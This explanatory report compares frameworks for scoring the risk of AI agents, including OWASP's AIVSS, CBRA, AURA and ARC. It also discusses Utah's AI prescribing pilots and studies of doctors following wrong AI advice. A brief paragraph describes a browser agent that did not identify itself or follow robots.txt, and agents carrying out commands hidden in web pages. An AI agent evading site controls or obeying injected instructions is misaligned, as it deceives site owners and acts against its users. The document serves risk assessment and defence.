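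The robot's low score comes partly from the invented ratings, and an assessor could justify a higher one. For instance, the description of high criticality mentions safety, and a 3 for criticality would raise the robot's score to 18. But the permission dimension concerns access to data and software, which a dangerous robot may not need. The guidance on impact divides harm into four layers: lost or corrupted data, disabled systems, bad decisions at scale, and lasting contamination of shared knowledge or models. Injury fits the general definition of impact but none of these layers, so an assessor who followed them strictly might give the robot a 1 for impact, for a total of 4.

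The four ratings also overlap, because CBRA defines impact as the greatest harm an agent could do given the autonomy and permissions its owner has granted. Cutting the purchasing agent's permission from 3 to 2 may therefore also lower its impact from 2 to 1, which would reduce the product from 54 to 18. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this sensitivity as an advantage, since small improvements to safeguards can reduce the score considerably. This does give companies a reason to make those improvements, but a two-thirds drop in the score does not show that the risk has fallen by as much.

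The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to keep the four ratings alongside the total, because systems with the same total can have very different risks. For example, if a clerk had to approve every order, the original purchasing agent's autonomy rating would fall to 1 and its total to 18, the same as the dosing tool's, but the two would still need different safeguards.

### Adding an uplift to a security flaw

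OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, instead designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score individual flaws in an agent, so one agent can have many scores. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, and Spektion, a security company, still described it as current in mid-2026.

The calculation begins with the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors that could make the flaw worse, and adds up the ratings. The rest is arithmetic:

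Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the flaw's score and 10, and the factors determine how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown an attack works, and 0.5 if no attack is known. The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

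Suppose a warehouse robot and an office agent contain the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 6.0. The office agent reads messages, updates records and passes work to other agents. The ratings in the last two columns are invented.

| Factor | What earns a 0 | What earns a 1 | Robot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person confirms every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 | 1 |
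| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 0 | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Wide range of signals drives its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Variable output with weak guards | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Every decision leaves a trace | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
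| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts between sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Switches between roles as it runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 1 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or run new code | 0 | 0.5 |
| Factor sum | | | 4 | 8 |

With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the robot's uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55, which brings its score to 7.6. The office agent's uplift is 4 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 3.10, which brings its score to 9.1. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, in which 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical, so a security team would repair the office agent first.

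That order could be right if the flaw exposes data, but it is harder to defend if the flaw lets an attacker feed the robot false readings about who is in the aisle. None of the ten factors directly measures physical injury or lost money, so a 500-kilogram robot gets the same ratings as a 5-kilogram one with the same software. A spending limit might at most lower the purchasing agent's rating for tools.

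The starting CVSS score could also reflect harm. But the impact measures that OWASP takes from CVSS concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, and OWASP's examples suggest that physical harm is hard to fit into them. In one, false data leads an autonomous agent to shut down a city's water supply. The flaw starts at 6.9, which is medium, and the rating includes no impact on any system beyond the one attacked. The uplift raises the score to 9.2, which is critical. In another example, a criminal uses a fake video identity to extort a chief executive, and the score rises from 7.4 to 9.3, slightly higher than for the water shutdown.

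### How the uplift compresses the scores

The uplift formula is easier to judge after some rearranging. Let *k* stand for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then:

AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × CVSS + *k* × 10

This is a weighted average of the flaw's own score and the maximum score of 10, and the agent's factors set the weights. The flaw's own score has a weight of about 22% for the office agent, where *k* is 0.776, and about 61% for the robot, where *k* is 0.388.

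A trivial flaw in a very agentic system can therefore outrank a serious one in a simpler machine. With the same multiplier and no mitigation, a flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 would score 8.0 in the office agent, while one with a CVSS score of 6.5 would score 7.9 in the robot. OWASP accepts that the ranking can change and tells companies to follow the new order. When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because fixing the flaw alone would make little difference. For example, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 when an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers.

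The uplift also brings scores closer together. The ten worked examples start between 2.1 and 9.4, spread over all four severity bands, and end between 7.1 and 10.0, with seven critical and three high. The final scores are therefore less useful than the original ones for deciding which of the ten to deal with first. A company's ordinary flaws may spread out more, since the examples illustrate dangerous cases, but the formula will narrow the range for any agent with a high factor sum.

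An earlier version of AIVSS averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent's features and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier, according to *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* by Lakera, a security company that contributed to the system. If the features score was the factor sum, the robot would have scored 4.9 and the office agent 6.8, both medium under the present bands. The robot's low factor sum would have pulled its result below the flaw's CVSS score of 6.0, whereas in version 0.8 an agent's features can only add to the CVSS score.

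Mitigation can still take the score below that starting point, and it is the only part of the calculation that could account for the robot's mechanical protection. An assessor might well call the robot's safety bumper a strong safeguard against this flaw, because it doesn't depend on the software. Multiplying by 0.67 would then lower the robot's score from 7.6 to 5.1. This reduction may be too large. No score can exceed 10 before mitigation, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is medium. A single judgement about safeguards can therefore rule out the top two bands for any agent, including a surgical robot. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and intends to adjust it once companies report how well their safeguards work.

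### Scores that give only an order

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells companies not to average scores across flaws. It also tells them to treat scores within one band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal, so the water shutdown and the extortion tie.

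The warning is sound, but it may also apply to the formula itself. Subtracting a CVSS score from 10 and taking a fraction of the remainder makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the guide to a separate software tool, describes CVSS scores as "ranked labels", and the tool sorts them into bands. If that description is right, calculating the uplift already involves the kind of arithmetic that the warning rules out for the results.

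CBRA has the same difficulty in a simpler form. It scores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, but nothing in its descriptions of the ratings shows that high is exactly three times low. Suppose it scored them 1, 2 and 5 instead, on the reasonable view that the worst cases are far worse than the middling ones. With the same ratings, the purchasing agent with a spending limit (high, medium, medium and medium) would go from 24 to 40. The dosing tool (high, low, medium and high) would go from 18 to 50 and overtake it.

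Rankings based on averages or weighted sums can change in the same way, because they also depend on the spacing between the numbers. A ranking based on the maximum does not change if every dimension uses the same labels, because the highest label stays the highest whatever numbers stand for the labels. This is an advantage of ARC's rule.

A company can also assess risk without arithmetic. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses decision trees, in which an assessor answers a series of questions to arrive at an action. The answers don't need point values, but someone still has to decide which answers lead to which action, and whether the same tree suits both a robot and a payment agent.

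### A weighted sum out of 100

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a framework that scores single actions, such as placing an order, instead of whole agents. Each action gets a risk score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, separately for each context in which the dimension applies. The formula averages twice and converts the result to a scale of 100:

Raw score = sum over dimensions of [dimension weight × sum over contexts of (context weight × score)]

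Normalised score = 100 × raw score ÷ total of the dimension weights

The context weights within a dimension add up to 1. Suppose fraud is one dimension for the purchasing agent, and that orders from known suppliers have a weight of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, while orders from unfamiliar websites have a weight of 0.1 and a score of 0.9. Each context contributes 0.09, so the fraud score is a low 0.18. This is reasonable if the weights reflect how often each context occurs and the agent's owner cares about average losses. It is less helpful for deciding whether to allow the agent onto unfamiliar websites at all.

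The dimensions can vary with the action. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared 11 governance frameworks to find common dimensions. Accountability appeared in all 11, transparency and fairness in ten, and privacy and human oversight in nine. They suggest, as an example, giving 50% of the weight to such core dimensions, 40% to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to dimensions specific to the action. Like a layered framework, this combines common criteria with tailored ones, and each group makes up half of the score. People can write the extra dimensions in advance, or a language model can generate them while the agent runs.

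Satta Chiris and Mishra say that normalising makes scores comparable across tasks and systems, so that the same thresholds can apply to all of them. Their sample thresholds approve actions automatically up to a score of 30, call for various safeguards from 30 to 60, and pass anything higher to a person. An invented case tests the claim:

| Dimensions | Weight | Robot drives a shelf past workers | Purchasing agent orders from a new supplier |
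|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Field-specific | 40% | 0.9 (machine safety) | 0.2 (payment rules) |
| Action-specific | 10% | 0.4 (blind corner) | 0.2 (wrong quantity) |
| Normalised score | | 50 | 50 |

Both actions score 50. The robot's score comes mainly from the risk that it could injure someone, and the purchasing agent's from poor records and a lack of clear accountability for its orders. Normalising puts both totals on a scale from 0 to 100, but it doesn't make 0.9 for machine safety equivalent to 0.9 for payment rules. Each adds 36 points, even if the first means a likely broken leg and the second a likely fine.

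Only the core scores, 0.2 and 0.8, are based on the same questions for both agents. An assessor can reasonably say that the order raises more concern about accountability or privacy than the robot's trip. But the harms that most distinguish the two agents, injury and lost money, probably belong in the other half of the score, where the questions differ.

Normalising, which divides by the total weight, stops an action with 20 dimensions from tending to score higher than one with five merely because there is more to add up. The choice of dimensions still affects the score, though. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to four dimensions of a robot's movement, and their scores average 0.8. The normalised score is 80, and the action goes to a person for a decision. If the assessor adds four dimensions about data with the same weight, and the robot scores close to 0 on them, the result falls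 to about 40 and the action no longer needs a person's decision. AURA leaves out contexts in which a dimension doesn't apply, which is better than ARC's automatic 1, but this doesn't prevent the drop because the robot does hold some data, so a score near 0 is legitimate. If a language model picks the dimensions, it could pick different ones for the same movement on different days.

The suggested 10% weight for action-specific dimensions is a separate weakness. Suppose a robot is about to pass through a gap where it could crush a worker against a wall. The action scores the maximum of 1.0 on the dimension for that danger and 0.2 on everything else. The total is 10 + 8 + 10 = 28, which is low enough for automatic approval under the sample thresholds.

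Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this. They also use the weighted variance of the scores to measure how unevenly the risk is spread, and suggest a targeted review of outliers when the total is low but the variance is high. An optional concentration measure multiplies the square root of the variance by 200, so it also runs from 0 to 100. In the crushing example, the variance is 0.0576, its square root is 0.24 and the concentration is 48, which a reviewer ought to notice. However, the sample thresholds use only the total. A company that adopted AURA would be wise to add a concentration limit to its approval rule, or to stop any action with a very high score on a dimension that concerns injury.

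### When a low score can offset a high one

The same invented CBRA ratings give different results under each rule. The weighted sum in the table gives impact 70% of the weight and each of the other factors 10%, which fits CBRA's stated focus on the worst case.

| Agent | Average | Product | Weighted sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 2.75 | 54 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Purchasing agent with a spending limit | 2.25 | 24 | 2.1 | 3 |
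| Dosing tool | 2.25 | 18 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Warehouse robot | 2.00 | 12 | 2.6 | 3 |

The purchasing agent ranks first under the average and the product, but the weighted sum ranks the dosing tool and the robot above it. All four tie under the maximum.

An average lets a low score offset a high one at a fixed rate, so one point less on permission cancels one point more on impact. This is acceptable only if a point is worth about the same everywhere. In an example from *Risk Scoring*, a guide to rating AI agents, an agent scores 5, 7, 7 and 5 on four parts of its potential damage. The average is 6.0, which is medium, even though one of the 7s is for access to secret keys and the guide describes the high band, which starts at 7, as "Credential exposure, system compromise".

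Weights change how much of one dimension it takes to offset another. In the table, one point of impact counts as much as seven points on any other dimension. The other three ratings can fall by at most six points in total, so they can't offset a one-point rise in impact. A large enough weight can therefore prevent a rise in one dimension from being offset at all, and a small one, like AURA's 10%, can leave a dimension with almost no influence. Whoever sets the weights is deciding how much data loss equals an injury, and it is better to state that decision explicitly than to leave it implicit in a formula.

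When ratings are multiplied, halving one cancels a doubling of another, so a low rating matters most when the others are high. Multiplying suits real quantities, such as the chance of a wrong order and its average cost, because an event that cannot happen causes no expected loss. Ratings from 1 to 3 are not quantities of that kind. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* adds that multiplying assumes the factors are independent, which CBRA's impact and permission ratings are not. For the dosing tool, a hospital could replace the autonomy rating with the measured share of bad doses that doctors fail to catch, which would make multiplying much easier to defend.

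With a maximum, a low rating cannot offset a high one. *Risk Scoring and Calibration*, a guide for companies, recommends taking the worst of four impact ratings so that a small effect on people's health does not hide a catastrophic effect on their rights. It also keeps all four ratings, because they show what kind of safeguard the system needs. The drawback is that further problems do not raise the score once one rating has reached the top. The purchasing agent with a spending limit, which has one 3 and three 2s, would be in the same tier as an agent with four 3s.

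## Deciding which kind an agent belongs to

Before applying criteria written for robots or for payment agents, someone has to decide which set a given agent falls under. The warehouse robot is easy to classify, but the purchasing agent is harder. It pays suppliers, calls other companies' software to do so, and may run overnight unsupervised, so it fits three of the seven types in ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues: transaction agent, tool-using agent and autonomous agent. Their example scores for those types are 15, 25 and 28 out of 36, and only the transaction agent falls below the high tier.

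ARC does not use the label to calculate its score, so a careful assessor should reach the same tier under any of the three labels. If an assessor starts from the example scores and adjusts them, the tier might vary with the label. The label matters more in a tailored framework because it determines which questions the assessor asks.

### Sorting by type, by properties and by product

Liu and colleagues separate their types of agent along four axes: main function, autonomy, surroundings, and authority and reach. Most of the type names refer to only one axis. "Transaction" describes a function, "physical" describes surroundings and "autonomous" describes supervision, so a single agent could fit all three types.

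Even the framework's own examples overlap, since Liu and colleagues use a question-answering agent to illustrate both knowledge assistants and decision support. The same agent would be medium risk as a knowledge assistant, with 14 points, and high risk as decision support, with 17. The difference presumably depends on how people use the answers, but a nurse can ask the same chatbot for the canteen's opening hours and then for the maximum dose of a drug.

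An agent's type is most useful for predicting the form harm will take. An assessor knows to look for injuries if the agent is physical, and for lost money if it makes payments. Type is a much weaker guide to the amount of harm, since surgical robots and robot vacuum cleaners are both physical agents.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give every agent a profile of four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5, instead of a single exclusive label. They link each property to a different aspect of oversight. The table includes two of their example profiles, for an early version of ChatGPT without tools and for a Waymo self-driving car.

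| Property | What it measures | What a higher level calls for | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does without direction | Closer monitoring and ways to override it | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | How much it can change, and in what surroundings | Stricter safety measures | 2 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | How well it handles goals with many parts | Better methods of checking what it is pursuing | 3 | 4 |
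| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can do | Rules that reach across several fields | 3 | 2 |

Efficacy comes closest to a measure of risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it by combining three degrees of impact (constrained, intermediate and comprehensive) with three environments. An agent in a simulated environment, such as a game, affects only the simulation. In a mediated environment it affects the world through people, and in a physical environment it affects objects directly. Constrained impact in a simulation is level 1, and each step up in impact or environment adds one level, up to 5. An agent that can only observe is at level 0.

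This gives advice more weight than a simple division between advising and acting would. If the dosing tool has an intermediate impact through doctors, it reaches level 3, the same as a robot with a constrained impact in a warehouse. The two may not pose equal risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for an agent's causal power and say the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting.

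The purchasing agent fits the matrix less well. A bank transfer needs no human intermediary and moves no tangible object, so neither "mediated" nor "physical" describes it properly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can use software tools. They treat its environment as mainly mediated, note that it can also affect the world more directly, and settle on level 3. A separate column for direct action through software would be clearer.

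Profiles work even for agents that fit more than one kind, because every agent gets a level on all four properties. But two agents with identical profiles could harm people in quite different ways, and an engineer choosing between a brake test and a spending limit needs to know how the agent could cause harm.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, sorts 30 agents by how people mainly use them, into 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Staufer and colleagues consider browser agents riskier because these can run in the background, start in response to events, and complete transactions directly. They list known security incidents or reported concerns for two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat applications and three of the 13 business platforms, which slightly supports their view. However, one more affected product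 in any category would noticeably change these proportions, and popular products probably attract more security researchers.

These categories are useful to a company buying office software, but of little use to the hospital or the warehouse, because the index covers only general-purpose agents. The dosing tool, the robot and an agent that only buys supplies are too specialised to be included.

### Whether a tool that only advises is an agent

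The dosing tool would fail another of the index's requirements, because Staufer and colleagues include only systems that can change things on a computer and choose their own tools. This excludes systems that only converse with users. ARC covers advisory tools, but only if its own test of agency is applied loosely.

That test comes from *What Is an Agent?* (2025) by Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and the law professor Daniel Martin Katz. As Liu and colleagues explain it, a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment, and can act on that environment. A system without these properties is "non-agentic". A full agentic system also repeats the cycle of perceiving and acting (iteration), changes its behaviour in response to feedback (adaptation), and has a defined point at which it stops (termination). An ordinary thermostat has only minimal agency. It has a goal,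 a sensor and a switch, and it repeats its cycle, but it doesn't learn from feedback and its task never ends.

Which kind of agent the dosing tool is depends on whether it acts on its environment. If that environment is the patient's body, the tool does not act, because it only displays a number. If the environment includes the doctor, the tool acts whenever its number changes what the doctor prescribes. ARC supports both readings. Its checklist can rule out the action property for knowledge assistants, on the grounds that they do not act on their environment, and then assigns them minimal agency based on goal and perception alone. Yet Liu and colleagues classify decision-support tools as full agentic systems in most cases, which implies that giving advice counts as acting. The question-answering agent, which appears under both types, would therefore count as acting under one label but not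 the other.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a more consistent answer. They hold that an agent must be able to influence its environment, but they count influence through people, so a tool that only advises can qualify.

Other comparisons of definitions find similar disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and finds a persistent gap in how they define agentic AI. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that some companies require an agent to adapt to feedback, while others apply the word to chat interfaces that run on fixed rules. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) proposes minimum requirements for agents and places systems that meet them on a spectrum with several dimensions.

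A stricter definition of "agent" would help researchers compare results, but it would not make the tools it excludes safer. A hospital that left its dosing tool out of the agent register would still need a way to assess it. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* avoids this problem by requiring staff to classify every AI system before deployment, whether or not it counts as an agent.

### A robot that orders its own parts

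Suppose a warehouse robot monitors its own brakes and orders new pads with a company card when the old ones wear thin. It is both a physical agent and a transaction agent. An assessor could use criteria for robots to test its stopping distance, and criteria for payment agents to check its spending limit and list of approved suppliers.

Both assessments could be done well and still miss how the two functions interact. If a fraudulent supplier sends the wrong pads, an $80 payment error can cause the brakes to fail. The safeguards can also work against each other. A $1,000 spending limit protects the company's money, but if the right pads cost $1,100 and the clerk who approves larger orders is on holiday, the robot may keep driving on worn brakes. A sensible design would stop the robot until the pads arrive. Neither set of criteria would necessarily require this, because the robot's assessor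 may assume that maintenance happens on time, and the payment assessor may assume that a blocked order does no harm.

### The acne prescriptions in Utah

The robot keeps the same functions from week to week, but a pilot in Utah shows that an agent can change kind even when its software stays the same. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review.

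| Patients | What the physician does | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | Decision-support tool |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Agent that acts, with a check on every case |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Agent that acts mostly unreviewed |

From the 101st patient on, the system is no longer a decision-support tool in the usual sense, because a person no longer makes the final decision. Mistakes are about as severe as before, since the list of treatments stays the same, but they are more likely to reach a patient. A later review can still limit the harm from an unsuitable cream, but it would come too late for a patient who had taken a fatal dose of another drug.

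This change affects the system's classification differently under each scheme. ARC would probably put the system in the high tier from the first patient because the system handles medical data, so the tier could not rise later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile would show higher autonomy but perhaps the same efficacy, because a pharmacist and the patient must still act before any treatment reaches the patient's skin. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, the level may not change if the patient counts as the user, because the role that shrinks is the physician's.

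Meeting the thresholds is also fairly weak evidence of safety by itself. A system that made a serious mistake in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out rates above roughly 0.6%. These figures assume the reviewing physicians notice every serious mistake.

Utah was able to set terms for the system without finding an existing category for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the office's agreements as adjusting how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. The contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the launch and states that it is not an endorsement. Writing terms for a single product is the most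 tailored approach possible. It suits a pilot, but a regulator could hardly write a contract for every agent on the market.

An earlier pilot shows that even a narrow task can provoke a dispute about categories. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, says that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes renewals as "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". Dinsmore says the main legal concern is the opposite view, that the system practises medicine by making judgements reserved for licensed professionals.

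In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The two pilots would not fit well under a single heading such as "prescribing agents", because they differ in both discretion and potential harm. Nolla's system has more discretion because it makes the initial choice of drug, while Doctronic's renews medicines that a clinician has already chosen but whose misuse could do more harm.

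### Choosing the lightest category

Anyone who benefits from lighter controls has an incentive to argue for the category that has them. Given ARC's examples, the developer of the purchasing agent would rather call it a transaction agent than a tool-using one. Criteria tailored to each kind of agent could strengthen this incentive, since a favorable label might let a developer avoid whole groups of tests.

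Staufer and colleagues describe a real dispute of this sort. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The AI company Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant" and so need not follow the file. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison is partly reasonable, since a user could have opened the same page by hand, but it is weaker for an agent that can visit thousands of pages and carry out commands hidden in one of them.

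Sales departments often have an incentive to overstate a product's autonomy. Jisc's *An Agentic AI Primer* (2026), from the British education technology body, notes that vendors apply "agent" to products that aren't really agentic. A company could therefore advertise a product as an autonomous agent and describe it on a risk form as decision support.

A developer could claim the lighter category without lying, because the customer may control the setting that matters. On HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, actions need a person's approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues note that automatically triggered agents can run without it. Even when a person approves each action, the review can be too brief to justify the lighter category. A clerk who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. These examples show that developers could easily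 choose a category to avoid scrutiny, but not how often they do.

### What to do with agents that fit several kinds

An assessor could apply the criteria for every kind that an agent fits. A robot that orders parts would then need both a brake test and a spending limit. This removes much of the incentive to pick a convenient label, because the robot's payments would be assessed even if it were called a machine. It also adds work, some of it duplicated, since both sets of criteria will probably cover activity logs. Assessors would also need to check separately how the functions interact, or they would miss problems such as a spending limit that blocks the robot's order for parts to replace its worn brakes.

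Taking the strictest result is simpler, and ARC already does this by giving a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. But this rule can leave the risk from the robot's payments out of its score. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the physical agent scores at least as high as the transaction agent on all twelve dimensions, so taking the higher score on each gives the robot with a company card 23 points, the same as without the card. Using the rescored transaction agent, which also totals 23 but scores 3 on different dimensions, would raise the combined total to 27, though the tier would still be high. The assessor can still use the strictest tier to set how much oversight the robot gets, as long as they keep the separate results.

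Neither method helps if the agent later changes. Stanford University, like Liu and colleagues, calls for a new assessment when an agent's capabilities change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regular reviews of each deployment, partly because they find no clear point at which one agent becomes another. Any list of triggers for reassessment should include reductions in human review, because a list limited to new software and new permissions would miss the Utah system's move from its first stage to its second. When the stages are known in advance, as in Utah, an assessor can score all of them before launch.

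Reassessment is impractical when an agent changes from one request to the next, as some chat products do. For configurable platforms, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. This cautious approach will overrate the agent of a customer who uses only the basic functions.

The label matters least when assessors score an agent's capabilities instead of its type. An assessor asks whether the agent can spend money, move something heavy or change a record, and applies the relevant criteria for each capability it has. Permissions and payment limits are easier to verify than a claim that the agent is "decision support". Staufer and colleagues similarly included Claude Code because it can do general tasks, although Anthropic advertises it for programming.

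This approach works poorly for agents that give advice. The dosing tool and the office-policy chatbot have nearly the same capabilities, since both read documents and display text. The dosing tool is dangerous only because of how people use that text. Stanford therefore also bases its tiers on a system's influence on decisions, and it lists medical diagnosis aids as an example of high risk. But its low-risk description covers systems with any one of several features, including being limited to read-only actions. A diagnosis aid that reads records and changes nothing fits that description too, so a developer who wanted the lighter controls could cite it.

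## Criteria for decision-support tools

The dosing tool can harm a patient only if a doctor accepts a wrong dose, so its risk depends on how often it recommends wrong doses, how often doctors accept them, and how much harm those doses cause.

Suppose two hospital wards each use the tool for 1,000 cases, and 5% of its suggestions are wrong, so each ward receives 50 wrong suggestions. Doctors on the first ward follow 60% of these and prescribe 30 wrong doses, while doctors on the second follow 20% and prescribe 10. To reduce the first ward's wrong doses to 10 without changing its doctors' behaviour, the developer would have to cut the tool's error rate from 5% to about 1.7%.

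A rubric based only on whether a human is in the loop gives both wards the same score. ARC does much the same, because Liu and colleagues give the lowest autonomy score to any system that needs a person for every action.

### How often professionals follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving professionals wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. A random half saw the original suggestions, while the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three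 of the six cases.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the altered ones.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. It was probably larger among physicians who read the suggestions, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Physicians were clearly still misled after taking the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Errors in half the cases are also far more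 than a hospital would tolerate.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues came closer to measuring the acceptance rate itself in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each of their 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they followed wrong advice about 35% of the time. Doctors who see a suggestion before forming their own view, as users of the dosing tool might, could well follow wrong advice more often.

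Other studies give very different rates. In a randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, found a much larger effect. The experimenters showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

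These studies count acceptance in different ways, and the mammography tool was simulated, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they vary too much for a rubric to use a standard acceptance rate, so an assessor needs a figure for the particular tool and its users. All of these experiments are also medical, and a loan officer may treat advice quite differently than a radiologist does.

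### What an assessor should measure

The most direct criterion is over-reliance, and measuring it fairly requires two rates. Chanda and colleagues report how often physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice (64.6%) and how often those who had been wrong adopted correct advice (64.3%). Both are needed because a doctor who ignores the tool would resist all its errors but gain nothing from it. The more cautious ward in the example could likewise be rejecting 80% of all suggestions, good and bad.

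A hospital can test whether doctors catch a tool's errors by planting wrong doses in the records of simulated patients, since it can't do this in live records. It can also use its logs to help work out the minimum share of errors that doctors miss. If the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and doctors change only 10 of its suggestions, they caught at most 10 of the 50 errors and missed at least 80%.

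Accuracy by subgroup matters because an overall error rate can hide a dangerously high rate in one group. Suppose a tool is used on 1,000 patients, 900 with healthy kidneys and 100 with kidney disease. If it is wrong for 27 of the patients with healthy kidneys (3%) and 23 of those with kidney disease (23%), its overall error rate is 5%. A doctor who has learned to trust the tool on patients with healthy kidneys may then accept its suggestions for patients with kidney disease.

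Calibrated confidence would help the doctor tell these cases apart. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the suggestions it marks as 90% certain are right. Users' own confidence is a poor substitute. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not. Their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool switched on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

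*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of confidence cues. In the trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear which helped. The case ratings were averaged from the outputs of three other language models, so a hospital could perhaps add such a check to a tool that gives no confidence figure. The result also means that an assessor who scores the tool without its display could misjudge how well doctors will review its suggestions.

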